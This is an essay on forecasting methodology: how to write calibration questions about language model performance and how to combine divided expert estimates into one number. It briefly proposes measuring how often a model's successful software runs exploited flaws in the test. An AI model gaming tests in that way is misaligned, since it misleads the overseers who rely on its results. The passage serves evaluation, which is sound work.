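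These mistakes have little to do with whether language models understand or reason. An organiser can find many of them by reading the experts' reasons, and can correct them before the final round by asking each forecaster whether they have checked the latest result, the maximum score and the exact rule for settling the question.

Some disagreements between individuals reflect different views of the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes one from 2025 about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on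 ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It argued that the comparison had a fundamental flaw, which a new round of human forecasts would not fix, and that models had not equalled superforecasters in its own work for clients. It also cited Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten the models in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That is no longer true. Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. Cowen's forecast was clearly the better one, whichever comparison is used.

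However, one good forecast, or even one good year, is little evidence of lasting skill. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey for 2025, but within weeks she judged her forecasts of task length for 2026 much too conservative. The AI Digest has run the survey again for 2026, so we can soon check whether the top forecasters from 2025 do well again.

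## Writing calibration questions for language model capabilities

An organiser can write calibration questions about anything a language model measurably does, such as the share of reworded claims it judges wrongly. Whether a model "really" understands can't be a calibration question, because nobody will ever be able to check the experts' answers. If the organiser chose a test to decide the answer, the experts' scores would show only how well they predict that test's results.

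Language models are an unusually convenient subject for calibration questions about measurable performance. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers would arrive within three to six months. But the organiser of a panel on language models can ask how a released model will handle 500 altered claims and run the test the next day.

### What a good question needs

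A good calibration question is in the experts' own field and has an answer they cannot look up. The answer becomes known before the agency has to decide, and the question tests a skill that also helps experts answer the target question.

Hanea and Nane prefer calibration questions about future results in the experts' own field. Their second choice is past results in that field or future results in a neighbouring one, and past results in a neighbouring field are a last resort. For the benefits agency, a question about how a model will decide claims is in the experts' field, while one about the price of AI chips is at best in a neighbouring field.

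They also want calibration questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions, citing two studies in which experts who gave better quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The questions also shouldn't test memory. Someone who remembers a table can answer "What did GPT-4 score on MMLU at its launch?", whereas experts have to weigh several uncertainties at once to answer the target question.

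Stopping experts from looking things up is harder in this field than in most, because they can ask a language model. When Lorenz and Fritz had models estimate hidden scores on cybersecurity tests, two models that anyone can download did about as well as the leading ones. The models' ranges were much worse than their best guesses and contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. A panelist who copied those ranges would probably look overconfident.

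If the answers to the calibration questions already exist, Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator present, in person or by video. If none of the answers exist yet, experts can work alone. The organiser can then let them use a model, provided they may also use it for the target question.

### Where the questions can come from

Questions about benchmark scores a few months ahead are the easiest to find, and a public leaderboard can settle them. But staff at a leading company may already know next month's score. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, includes many ways to word questions. Several of the questions it rates most important depend on the best estimate of a "resolution council", so they may test how well experts predict the council's estimate.

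Bodies that test models, such as METR and AISI, may have unpublished results that could be used as calibration questions. Hanea and Nane suggest something similar for public health, using confidential reports of salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces. Because the results already exist, the organiser can score the experts the same day. However, the testing body's staff know the result, and the company that made the model may too, so neither should answer that question. The testing body may also be tempted to offer its most surprising results, which would make every expert look overconfident. Choosing at random from all its finished tests avoids this.

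Altered versions of known problems are probably the agency's best source of calibration questions. It can have someone rewrite past claims whose correct decisions it knows, then keep the new versions sealed until the test. Nobody can look up the result, and the task closely resembles the target task. One writer's changes may all confuse a model in the same way, so several people should write them.

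#### Single test items

Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, asked players for the probability that GPT-4 would answer each question in a series correctly, then showed them how well calibrated they were. Carlini warns that later models probably behave very differently.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) showed people one answer from a human or a language model and had them predict whether the same respondent would get another question right. When they expected a correct answer, they were right more often about humans than about language models. A panelist who judges a model as they would judge a person will make the same mistake.

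A single question gives very little information. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions. Over twelve questions, a forecaster who says 70% each time expects 8.4 successes and one who says 60% expects 7.2, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 1.6.

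Hanea and Nane add that the Classical Model needs many more calibration questions when the answers are yes or no, and that organisers shouldn't mix these with questions about quantities. The simplest solution is to group items and ask what percentage of 400 items the model will solve.

#### Controlled trials

Most policymakers care about what happens when people use the models, and trials of AI assistance come closest to measuring that. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. Beforehand, 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts predicted that the tools would cut the time per task by 39% and 38% respectively. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools. The result describes the tools of early 2025, but predicting it was an excellent calibration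 question because the experts had a detailed description of the trial and couldn't have known the answer.

But the organisers asked for a single number, so nobody can tell which experts knew how uncertain they should be. A panel on a biology trial did better. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the non-profit Active Site, describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks involved in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025.

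In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. They scored the quantile forecasts on twelve questions, which makes the exercise close to what the benefits agency needs.

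Results from small trials are noisy. In groups of about 76, those percentages correspond to four and five people. If the true success rate with AI had been 10%, chance could easily have produced anything from about 4% to 17%. Experts therefore need to know that they are forecasting the reported result, not the true rate, and to widen their ranges to allow for chance.

Trials are also scarce and slow, and the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear. Organisers can search registries for trials that will report in the next few months. They can also give the registered plan to a language model and use its forecast as a baseline for the experts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested such forecasts against results released after the models' training data ended, and found them useful as a starting point for policy and research.

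### Predicting success from what an item demands

A forecaster can predict little about a single item from a benchmark average. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME problems, but a forecaster can't tell from that figure whether the model will solve the next one, even if the problem is obviously easy or hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) address this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by describing what each item requires.

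A language model rated 16,108 test items on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. In a well-known puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

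Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on the items and worked out how each model's success fell as the demands rose. Suppose a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only 2. In practice, a statistical model trained on the demand levels makes the prediction. It predicted success better than methods that used the items' text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

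An organiser could use the scales to check whether calibration items resemble the target. If benefits claims demand a lot of reading and moderate logical reasoning, a set of short, very hard mathematics problems tests what experts know about different abilities. The organiser could also use the scales to find features of a test that distort its score. A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will score about 70%. One that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. An expert who knows exactly what the model can do could still misjudge both results by overlooking the format.

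The method needs a model's results on a large set of rated items, so it can't predict how an unbuilt model will do in December 2027. But it does allow Zhou and colleagues, in the supplement to their paper, to ask how much language models reason, which is a more useful question than whether they can. A model's level on a reasoning scale can be the answer to a calibration question, though a sceptic may still deny that the scale measures reasoning.

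### Twelve questions that carry the information of two

The abilities of language models tend to rise together. For example, a model that is good at creating malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). An expert who underestimates one new model may therefore be wrong on most of the questions at once.

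Suppose an expert's errors on *n* questions are equally variable and have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. The questions carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For twelve questions with an average correlation of 0.5, this is 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps:

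| Average correlation | 12 questions are worth | 100 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Expert B, who had five of ten true answers above the 95% quantile, got an accuracy score of 0.0006. If the ten questions had an average correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 1.8 independent questions, and the score would be about 0.37. One model may have surprised B. The adjustment is rough because the formula strictly applies to averages, but it shows that ten correlated questions may be weak evidence of an expert's accuracy.

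An expert who underestimates progress will make correlated errors across questions, even if half of the questions are phrased as error rates. The expert will guess too low on the scores and too high on the error rates, so the misses will fall on both sides and hide the bias that causes them. Varying the models, the companies, the kind of task and the way people are involved helps more. The organiser needs several rounds to measure the correlation, because in a single round a year of fast progress looks the same as a habit of underestimating.

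### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that almost nothing is left to predict. If the leading score is 96% and the remaining problems have faulty answer keys, every competent expert will forecast about 96%, and the result won't show which of them forecasts better. A score between about 20% and 80% leaves room for disagreement.

Benchmark problems that leak into training data cause a different error. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems of some type, but 30% of the benchmark's problems were in its training data and it solves all of those. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. An expert who forecast 60% will then get a worse forecasting score than one who forecast 72%, despite having understood the model better. Organisers can avoid this by writing new problems and keeping them sealed until the test. If they want to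 use a public benchmark anyway, they can add a second question about a fresh set of similar problems to see how far the two results differ.

### Whether skill at predicting scores transfers

Experts may agree about a model's test score but disagree about how well it will do in real use. Suppose two advisers expect the model to decide 6% of audited claims wrongly. One thinks it will do about as well with live claims and forecasts a 7% error rate. The other expects missing documents and confused telephone notes to cause more errors, and forecasts 20%.

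If the first adviser does better on questions about tests and gets 80% of the weight, the combined forecast for live claims is 9.6%. If the second does better and gets that weight, the forecast is 17.4%. The weights change the forecast by almost eight points, even though the questions didn't cover what the advisers disagree about.

In the programming trial, Becker and colleagues also asked the developers how long each task would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, but they expected AI to cut the time by 24% when it actually added 19%. Calibration questions about task length would have made them look well informed without revealing their error about the effect of AI.

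In biology, too, test results differed from practical results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In Active Site's laboratory, however, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. Someone who correctly predicted the first result might well have been wrong about the second.

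Parry and colleagues could compare respondents' accuracy on calibration questions with their answers to a target question. The target question asked for the chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% among all 77 respondents and 0.18% among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results best. Weighting by performance would have changed the estimate somewhat, but nobody knows whether it would have improved it. All twelve calibration questions concerned one trial, so the best scorers may just have been the people who expected novices to do badly.

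Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on checkable questions as necessary for trusting an estimate, but not as proof that the estimate is right. I think it is sensible to treat human experts the same way until someone shows that weights based on checkable questions transfer to questions that can't yet be checked.

### A set for the benefits agency

The panel could meet in February 2027 and answer the twelve questions below and the agency's target question about the December 2027 audit, all in random order. Models A and B are leading models from different companies, and Model C is a smaller model that anyone can download.

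| | What the experts estimate | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| | **Altered claims, tested by an outside auditor** | |
| 1 | Percentage of 500 claims that Model A decides wrongly after a rewrite in informal speech | March |
| 2 | Percentage of 500 claims that Model B decides wrongly after the addition of ten pages of inessential letters | March |
| 3 | Percentage of 300 case notes with a planted error in which Model C carries the error into its decision | March |
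| | **Unpublished results, drawn by lot and sealed** | |
| 4 | Percentage of tax questions that Model A answered correctly | Same day |
| 5 | Percentage of Model B's successful software runs that exploited a flaw in the test | Same day |
| 6 | Percentage of Polish-language letters that Model C summarised without a serious mistake | Same day |
| | **Benchmarks and new problems** | |
| 7 | Highest score on a named benchmark by 30 June, where the best score is now 40% | July |
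| 8 | Percentage of 300 new problems in the same style that the top-scoring model solves | July |
| 9 | Percentage of 400 new logic problems, rated 3 or 4 for reasoning, that Model B solves | March |
| | **People working with models** | |
| 10 | Percentage change in time per case when caseworkers in a registered trial can use a model | July |
| 11 | Percentage of Model A's draft decisions that caseworkers overturn in a pilot from April to June | July |
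| 12 | Percentage of letters drafted with Model B in which a reviewer, unaware of how they were written, finds a serious error | June |

The full wording of the first question might be:

"On 1 March 2027 the auditor will take 500 past claims that the version of Model A named here decides correctly. Three writers will rewrite them as informal first-person accounts without changing any fact that affects the decision. What percentage of Model A's decisions on the rewritten claims will be wrong? The auditor will report refusals separately. Please give the values that you think the result has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below."

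If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group of three questions and 0.1 between groups, the average over all pairs is about 0.17. The twelve questions are then worth about four independent ones. That is twice as many as twelve benchmark scores with a correlation of 0.5 would provide, but still very few.

#### The pilot

Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people who know the field review the questions. These reviewers can't join the panel, because they have worked on the questions. They should answer the whole set under realistic conditions, note how long it takes, and mark anything ambiguous. The auditor should also try each kind of alteration on a few other claims. If Model A gets almost none wrong, the answers will cluster near zero, where experts find it hard to give three different quantiles. In that case, the writers need to make the alterations harder.

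Some questions will still have to be annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that this happens to about 8% of questions on Metaculus. At that rate, a set of twelve has a 63% chance of losing at least one. In their sample of 100 computer-generated questions, a human checker annulled three because the data weren't available, in one case due to a US government shutdown. The agency should therefore write three spare questions and decide in advance the order in which they will replace any that are annulled. Asking all 15 from the start would also meet the minimum that Hanea and Nane recommend.

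Experts who aren't used to probabilities need practice before they estimate them. Murray and colleagues gave their experts simple calibration exercises before asking about AI risk, and the agency could do the same with questions about the weather.

#### When to use equal weights

According to Hemming and colleagues, panels that use the Classical Model usually agree beforehand to adopt whichever combination scores best on the calibration questions, an in-sample comparison that favours performance weighting. The agency could instead agree to use performance weights only if all of these conditions hold:

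1. At least ten questions have answers by 31 July, including any spares.
2. At least one expert has an accuracy score of 0.05 or more. When all the experts are very badly calibrated, Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice.
3. Performance weights beat equal weights on questions that didn't help to set them. The analyst sets the weights with three of the four groups, tests them on the remaining group, and repeats this for each group. Performance weights have to win all four times.

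If any condition fails, every expert gets the same weight. Three questions are too few for the Classical Model's accuracy score, so the comparison in the third condition should use a score for quantile forecasts, like the one Parry and colleagues used. Leaving out whole groups matters because otherwise related questions would be used both to set the weights and to test them.

If the two methods were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, performance weights would win at least three times out of four in 31% of cases, but all four times in only 6%. The rule will sometimes reject weights that would have helped. I would accept that risk when the information amounts to about four questions.

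The analyst should apply the rule before opening the experts' answers to the target question, so that nobody can choose weights to get a convenient result. If important new models appear before July, the agency can ask the target question again and apply the same weights to the new answers.

### A study that would test transfer

To find out whether the weights transfer, researchers need target questions that eventually get answers too. They would give several panels a set like the one above, calculate the weights, and publish them before any target result is known. Each panel would also forecast outcomes at increasing distances from the calibration questions:

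- the same test on next year's models
- a different test of the same ability
- error rates when an agency uses the model for real cases
- the effect on staffing or costs

The researchers would then compare performance weights with equal weights at each distance. Hemming and colleagues note that nobody knows how far calibration questions can be from the target before they stop predicting performance on it. If performance weights did better than equal weights for next year's models but not for real cases, the agency could use performance weights for its audit forecast and equal weights for its forecast of live errors.

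The study would have to run for several years. Thirty target questions that all resolve in one year, with an average correlation of 0.5, provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Spreading them over five years, six per year, raises that to about 8.6 if surprises in different years are unrelated. Researchers should also include panels whose experts disagree about what scores mean, since misplaced weights would do the most harm there.

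An easier test could start with existing data. Some people have probably answered the AI Digest's surveys for both 2025 and 2026, and LEAP has questioned many of the same experts since 2025. Researchers could use the earlier answers to set each person's weight, then test those weights on the later answers. This would show whether skill lasts from one year to the next, but not whether it extends to an agency's own cases, because most of the questions concern benchmarks, company revenue and other public figures.

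## Combining divided estimates into one number, or declining to

Most panels on language models will probably give every expert the same weight until someone shows that performance weights based on calibration questions also work for questions like the benefits agency's. The organiser still has to choose a formula for combining the estimates, and the choice matters most when the experts have split into two groups.

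Suppose the model will pass the December 2027 audit if it wrongly decides at most 10% of the reworded claims. The agency asks ten experts for the probability that it will pass. Five sceptics say 5% and five optimists say 80%.

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5 × 5% + 5 × 80%) / 10 | 42.5% |
| Median | Midpoint of the fifth and sixth answers, 5% and 80% | 42.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | √(0.0526 × 4) = 0.459, which is a probability of 0.459 / 1.459 | 31% |

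The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 5% is odds of 0.0526 and 80% is odds of 4. The geometric mean of ten numbers is the tenth root of their product. For five estimates of 5% and five of 80%, the geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 0.0526 × 4.

Nobody on the panel believes 42.5% or 31%. The sceptics would call both figures far too high, and the optimists far too low. The pooled number can still be a better forecast than a randomly chosen expert's. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the mean of 42.5% scores 0.33 if the model passes, while the ten experts' scores average 0.47. If the model fails, the scores are 0.18 and 0.32. The difference is 0.14 in both cases, which is the variance of the ten forecasts. Whichever camp turns out to be closer will have a better score than the mean, but the agency doesn't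 yet know which camp that is.

### What each formula assumes

The median is useful when most answers form one cluster and a few are far from it. In a split panel, it depends on which camp is larger, even by one member. If one sceptic changes sides, the median jumps from 42.5% to 80%, while the mean rises to 50% and the geometric mean of odds to 41%.

The mean suits an agency that thinks one camp has the right account of the model but has no idea which. The agency then gives each camp's figure, 5% and 80%, a 50% chance of being right, which comes to 42.5%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes the same problem with two experts, one estimating 1% and the other 10%, and someone who can't tell which of them to trust. The mean of their estimates is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

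The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have all seen the same evidence but interpret it differently. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend it with a condition called external Bayesianity, which requires that when everyone learns something new, the pooled answer should be the same whether the updating happens before or after the organiser combines the experts' answers.

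Say the agency publishes a good trial result, which all ten experts consider four times as likely if the model will pass as if it will fail. Each expert's odds are multiplied by four, so the sceptics move from 5% to 17% and the optimists from 80% to 94%. The geometric mean of their new odds gives 65%, the same as updating the old pooled figure of 31%. The arithmetic mean depends on whether the agency averages before or after updating. Averaging the experts' new probabilities gives 56%, but updating their old average of 42.5% gives 75%. An official who controlled when the experts saw the trial result could therefore move the pooled figure by 19 points.

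The gap arises because averaging the new answers keeps the camps' weights equal, although the optimists had given the good result a higher probability. Suppose a model that will pass has an 80% chance of a good result, and one that won't has a 20% chance. The sceptics then gave a good result a 23% chance, and the optimists gave it 68%. An agency that began with equal trust in the two camps should now weight them at about 25% and 75%, which makes the weighted average of their new answers 75%. So anyone who uses the mean for this reason should change the weights as evidence arrives.

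One weakness of the geometric mean is that its result can depend on how the organiser divides the outcomes. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, note that the formula works only over a stated list of possibilities. Suppose the organiser splits "pass" into "narrow pass" and "comfortable pass". The sceptics divide their 5% into 4.5% and 0.5%, while the optimists divide their 80% into 10% and 70%. Nobody has changed their mind about the chance of a pass, yet pooling the three outcomes geometrically and adding the two kinds of pass gives 22% instead of 31%. The arithmetic mean stays at 42.5% however finely the organiser splits the outcomes.

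The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small probabilities. If the sceptics said 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would fall only to 40%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 6%. That larger drop is reasonable if the sceptics can tell a one in a thousand chance from a one in twenty chance. There is reason to doubt they can, because a change of answer format in the survey on human extinction moved the median from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

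Dietrich and List conclude that the mean is defensible as a fair procedure, since it gives each expert a fixed weight, but not as the best use of the experts' evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, also find no formula that works in every case. The choice of formula hardly matters when the answers are close together. If experts say 30%, 40% and 50%, both formulas give about 40%. If switching formulas changes the result a lot, the organiser should look at the individual answers before reporting anything.

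### Pushing the pooled answer away from 50%

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious, so some organisers *extremize* them, which usually means moving the pooled figure further from 50%. One way is to square the odds, which would turn the panel's mean of 42.5% into 35%, and its 31% into 17%.

A coin example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows when extremizing is justified. A coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with all values equally likely. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each now gives a 2/3 chance that the next toss will be heads. If they saw the same toss, the right combined estimate is 2/3. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right combined estimate is 3/4.

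Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain the difference by what the experts knew at the start. Each report of 2/3 mixes one toss with the same initial 50%, so averaging the reports counts that 50% twice. For this case their formula adds three quarters of each report and then subtracts half of the starting probability:

0.75 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

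If several experts have moved their estimates in the same direction because of different evidence, someone who had all of it should move further than the average expert did, as *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) points out. Shifting the average further in that direction is called extremizing. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) cites a study in which extremizing improved forecasts of international events, though the paper calls the usual techniques ad hoc. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, under its model of how experts' information differs, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm.

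The agency's panel is a poor candidate for squaring the odds because its members have moved in opposite directions, so there is no shared conclusion to strengthen. Squaring also magnifies the effect of who is on the panel. Replacing two sceptics with two optimists would raise the mean by 15 points, from 42.5% to 57.5%. After squaring the odds, the same replacement would raise the result by 29 points, from 35% to 65%.

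Lichtendahl and colleagues push forecasts away from the probability that everyone would have given before seeing their own evidence, which is not necessarily 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about one day in ten, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. If similar models had passed only 10% of past audits, the panel's 31% would already be a large move upward, and squaring the odds would push it back down towards 10%.

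If the organiser assumes that all ten experts have completely separate evidence, the pooled probability depends heavily on the probability they started from. For such cases, Dietrich and List describe *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies together the effects of everyone's evidence on the odds. If all ten experts started at 50%, each sceptic's evidence divided the odds by 19 and each optimist's multiplied them by 4. The sceptics' evidence was stronger, so the pooled probability is 0.04%. If everyone started at 20%, each sceptic's evidence divided the odds by only 4.75, while each optimist's multiplied them by 16, and the pooled probability is 99%. Both results are far too confident for an evenly divided panel.

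Experts on language models have usually read many of the same papers and seen the same benchmark scores, and after a Delphi they have also read one another's reasons. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information weakens the case for extremizing, and can even justify pulling the average back towards the starting point. Extremizing also makes a shared mistake worse. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' average forecast for an olympiad gold medal was about 5%. That was already a very poor forecast, and squaring the odds would have reduced it to 0.3%.

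An organiser could use calibration questions to find out how far to adjust the pooled figure, but twelve questions that carry only about as much information as four are not enough. Without a much longer record, the agency should leave the figure unadjusted.

### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

Now suppose the agency asks two experts what percentage of the reworded claims the model will decide wrongly. They give these quantiles:

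| | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sceptic | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Average of the quantiles | 16 | 19.5 | 23 |
| Average of the distributions | about 2 | anywhere in the gap | about 39 |

Averaging the quantiles column by column gives a 90% range of 16% to 23%. Both experts consider a result in that range very unlikely, but a reader who saw only the average would think the panel was fairly sure of it. Cooke and colleagues give a similar example, in which ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 average to 5 to 6, and call the practice "a very common and rather severe mistake".

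Averaging the distributions means averaging the probabilities that the two experts give to each possible result. The combined distribution has one peak near 4% and another near 35%, with almost no probability between them. Its 90% range is about 2% to 39%, which correctly shows how little the panel has ruled out. Its median isn't informative, because half of the probability lies below the gap and half above it, so the median could fall anywhere in the gap. An organiser who reports only the median can therefore still hide the disagreement, while a chart of the whole distribution shows it.

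Combined distributions with two peaks aren't always right. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who toss the same coin 100 times each, one getting 70 heads and the other 30. If they started with the same open-minded view of the coin, they should add up their data. The total is 100 heads in 200 tosses, which gives a single peak at 50%. Averaging their distributions instead leaves peaks near 30% and 70%. Pooling the distributions geometrically puts the peak at 50% but gives the combined data only half their weight, as if there had been 50 heads in 100 tosses.

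So if two auditors have tested the model on separate samples of claims, the agency should ask for their counts and add them together. A gap as large as the one between the coin-tossers would almost never arise by chance from the same coin, so the agency should also be suspicious of one that large. The auditors may have used different versions of the model, or counted refusals differently. If the optimist and the sceptic have seen the same test results and disagree about whether they will hold for new claims, there are no separate counts to add, and the two peaks describe the disagreement well.

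### The "surprisingly popular" answer

A majority can be wrong when most people know an obvious fact and only a few know the decisive one. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, while a minority say no because they know the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because the two groups are about equally confident.

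Prelec and colleagues ask each person for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to say yes. They choose the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know roughly how others would vote in each case, but not which case is real, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than predicted. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, and the method selects it correctly even though most people voted yes.

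Over 490 yes-or-no items, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. For most of the general knowledge questions, people had predicted a split between 40% and 60%, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

Art professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned towards a low price. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying that it cost more than $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time, because voting counted the same caution again for each voter. AI experts who all start from the belief that breakthroughs are rare could make the same error, and the rule might correct it if an informed minority knew better.

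The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 contains both numbers needed to apply the rule. Of the researchers who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The average prediction of that share was 49%. Agreement was two points higher than predicted, so according to the rule, such a model could understand language in that sense.

A two-point difference is far too small to support that conclusion. At most 327 people took a side, so sampling error alone is at least five points in either direction. Michael and colleagues also collected the predictions in bands 20 points wide and counted each band as its midpoint, so predictions of 41% and 59% both count as 50%.

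The result may also depend on who replied, since Americans were overrepresented and more likely than others to agree. If their share of respondents had matched their 35% share of the main association's members, overall agreement would have been about 46%. That is below the predicted 49%, so the rule would have given "disagree" as the answer.

On other items the surprise was much larger. Half of the respondents agreed that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, at least 12 points more than they had predicted. The rule clearly favours that view, but progress since then has come mostly from models without such built-in structure. The rule's answer therefore looks weaker now, though the statement could still prove true of some problem.

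Even a large surprise on the item about understanding would settle little, because respondents used their own definitions. The rule assumes that everyone is answering the same question and that it has one right answer. Suppose that 51% of researchers use a loose sense of "understand" that makes the statement true, and 49% use a strict sense that makes it false, so everyone is right by their own definition. If they had predicted only 40% agreement, the rule would select "agree" because agreement was 11 points higher than predicted, but that would only show that the loose definition was more common than people had thought.

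The agency could use the rule for its own question, since everyone knows what counts as a pass. It would ask each expert whether a pass is more likely than not, and how many of the ten experts will say yes. If five say yes and the average prediction was 3.5, the answer under the rule is yes. But on such a small panel, one expert changing their mind moves the vote by ten percentage points. An expert could also help their own side by predicting a low vote for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers. The rule also gives no probability, and the agency may well need to know whether the chance of a pass is 55% or 95%.

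### When the majorities contradict one another

Breaking a disputed question into parts and voting on each can create a new problem. Suppose three experts vote on three statements, and all agree that the third follows from the first two.

| | The model passes altered tests | Passing them shows reasoning | The model reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
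| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent. Expert 2 thinks the model passes by some other means, and Expert 3 accepts the test but thinks the model fails it. Yet a majority accepts each premise, and a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma.

An organiser can avoid the contradiction by having the panel vote only on the premises or only on the conclusion. Voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them gives the answer that the model reasons, while voting directly on the conclusion gives the answer that it doesn't. The experts' opinions are the same in both cases, so the organiser's choice of procedure determines the answer.

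Asking for probabilities removes the outright contradiction but leaves some of the problem. Suppose each expert replaces "yes" with 90% and "no" with 10% for the two premises, treats the premises as independent, and thinks that the model reasons only if both are true. The three experts then give 81%, 9% and 9% for the conclusion, an average of 33%. But each premise averages 63%, and multiplying those averages gives 40%. Dietrich and List note that averaging often fails in this way, because it can make two things look related when every expert thinks they are unrelated. In a separate paper, they explore pooling opinions on the premises, which would give 40% here.

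The agency should treat the two premises differently. It can test whether the model passes. If it does, Expert 3 will have to accept that the model reasons, and the majority will change. No test can show whether passing is enough for reasoning, because that depends on what people mean by "reasoning". The agency should report the two-to-one split on that premise along with the experts' reasons, and base its own decision on the error rate.

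### The case against a single number

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, objected in the context of climate change that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. The agency's panel has five optimists and five sceptics because the organiser took care to recruit both camps. The mean would have been 65% with eight optimists and two sceptics, and 20% with two optimists and eight sceptics, but in neither case would the agency have learned anything new about the model.

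The midpoint between two estimates can also be the worst value to plan for. The agency can manage with a small appeals team if the model will decide 4% of reworded claims wrongly, but should abandon the plan if it will decide 35% wrongly. Planning for 19.5% might lead the agency to hire a large team of reviewers, which would be a mistake in either case.

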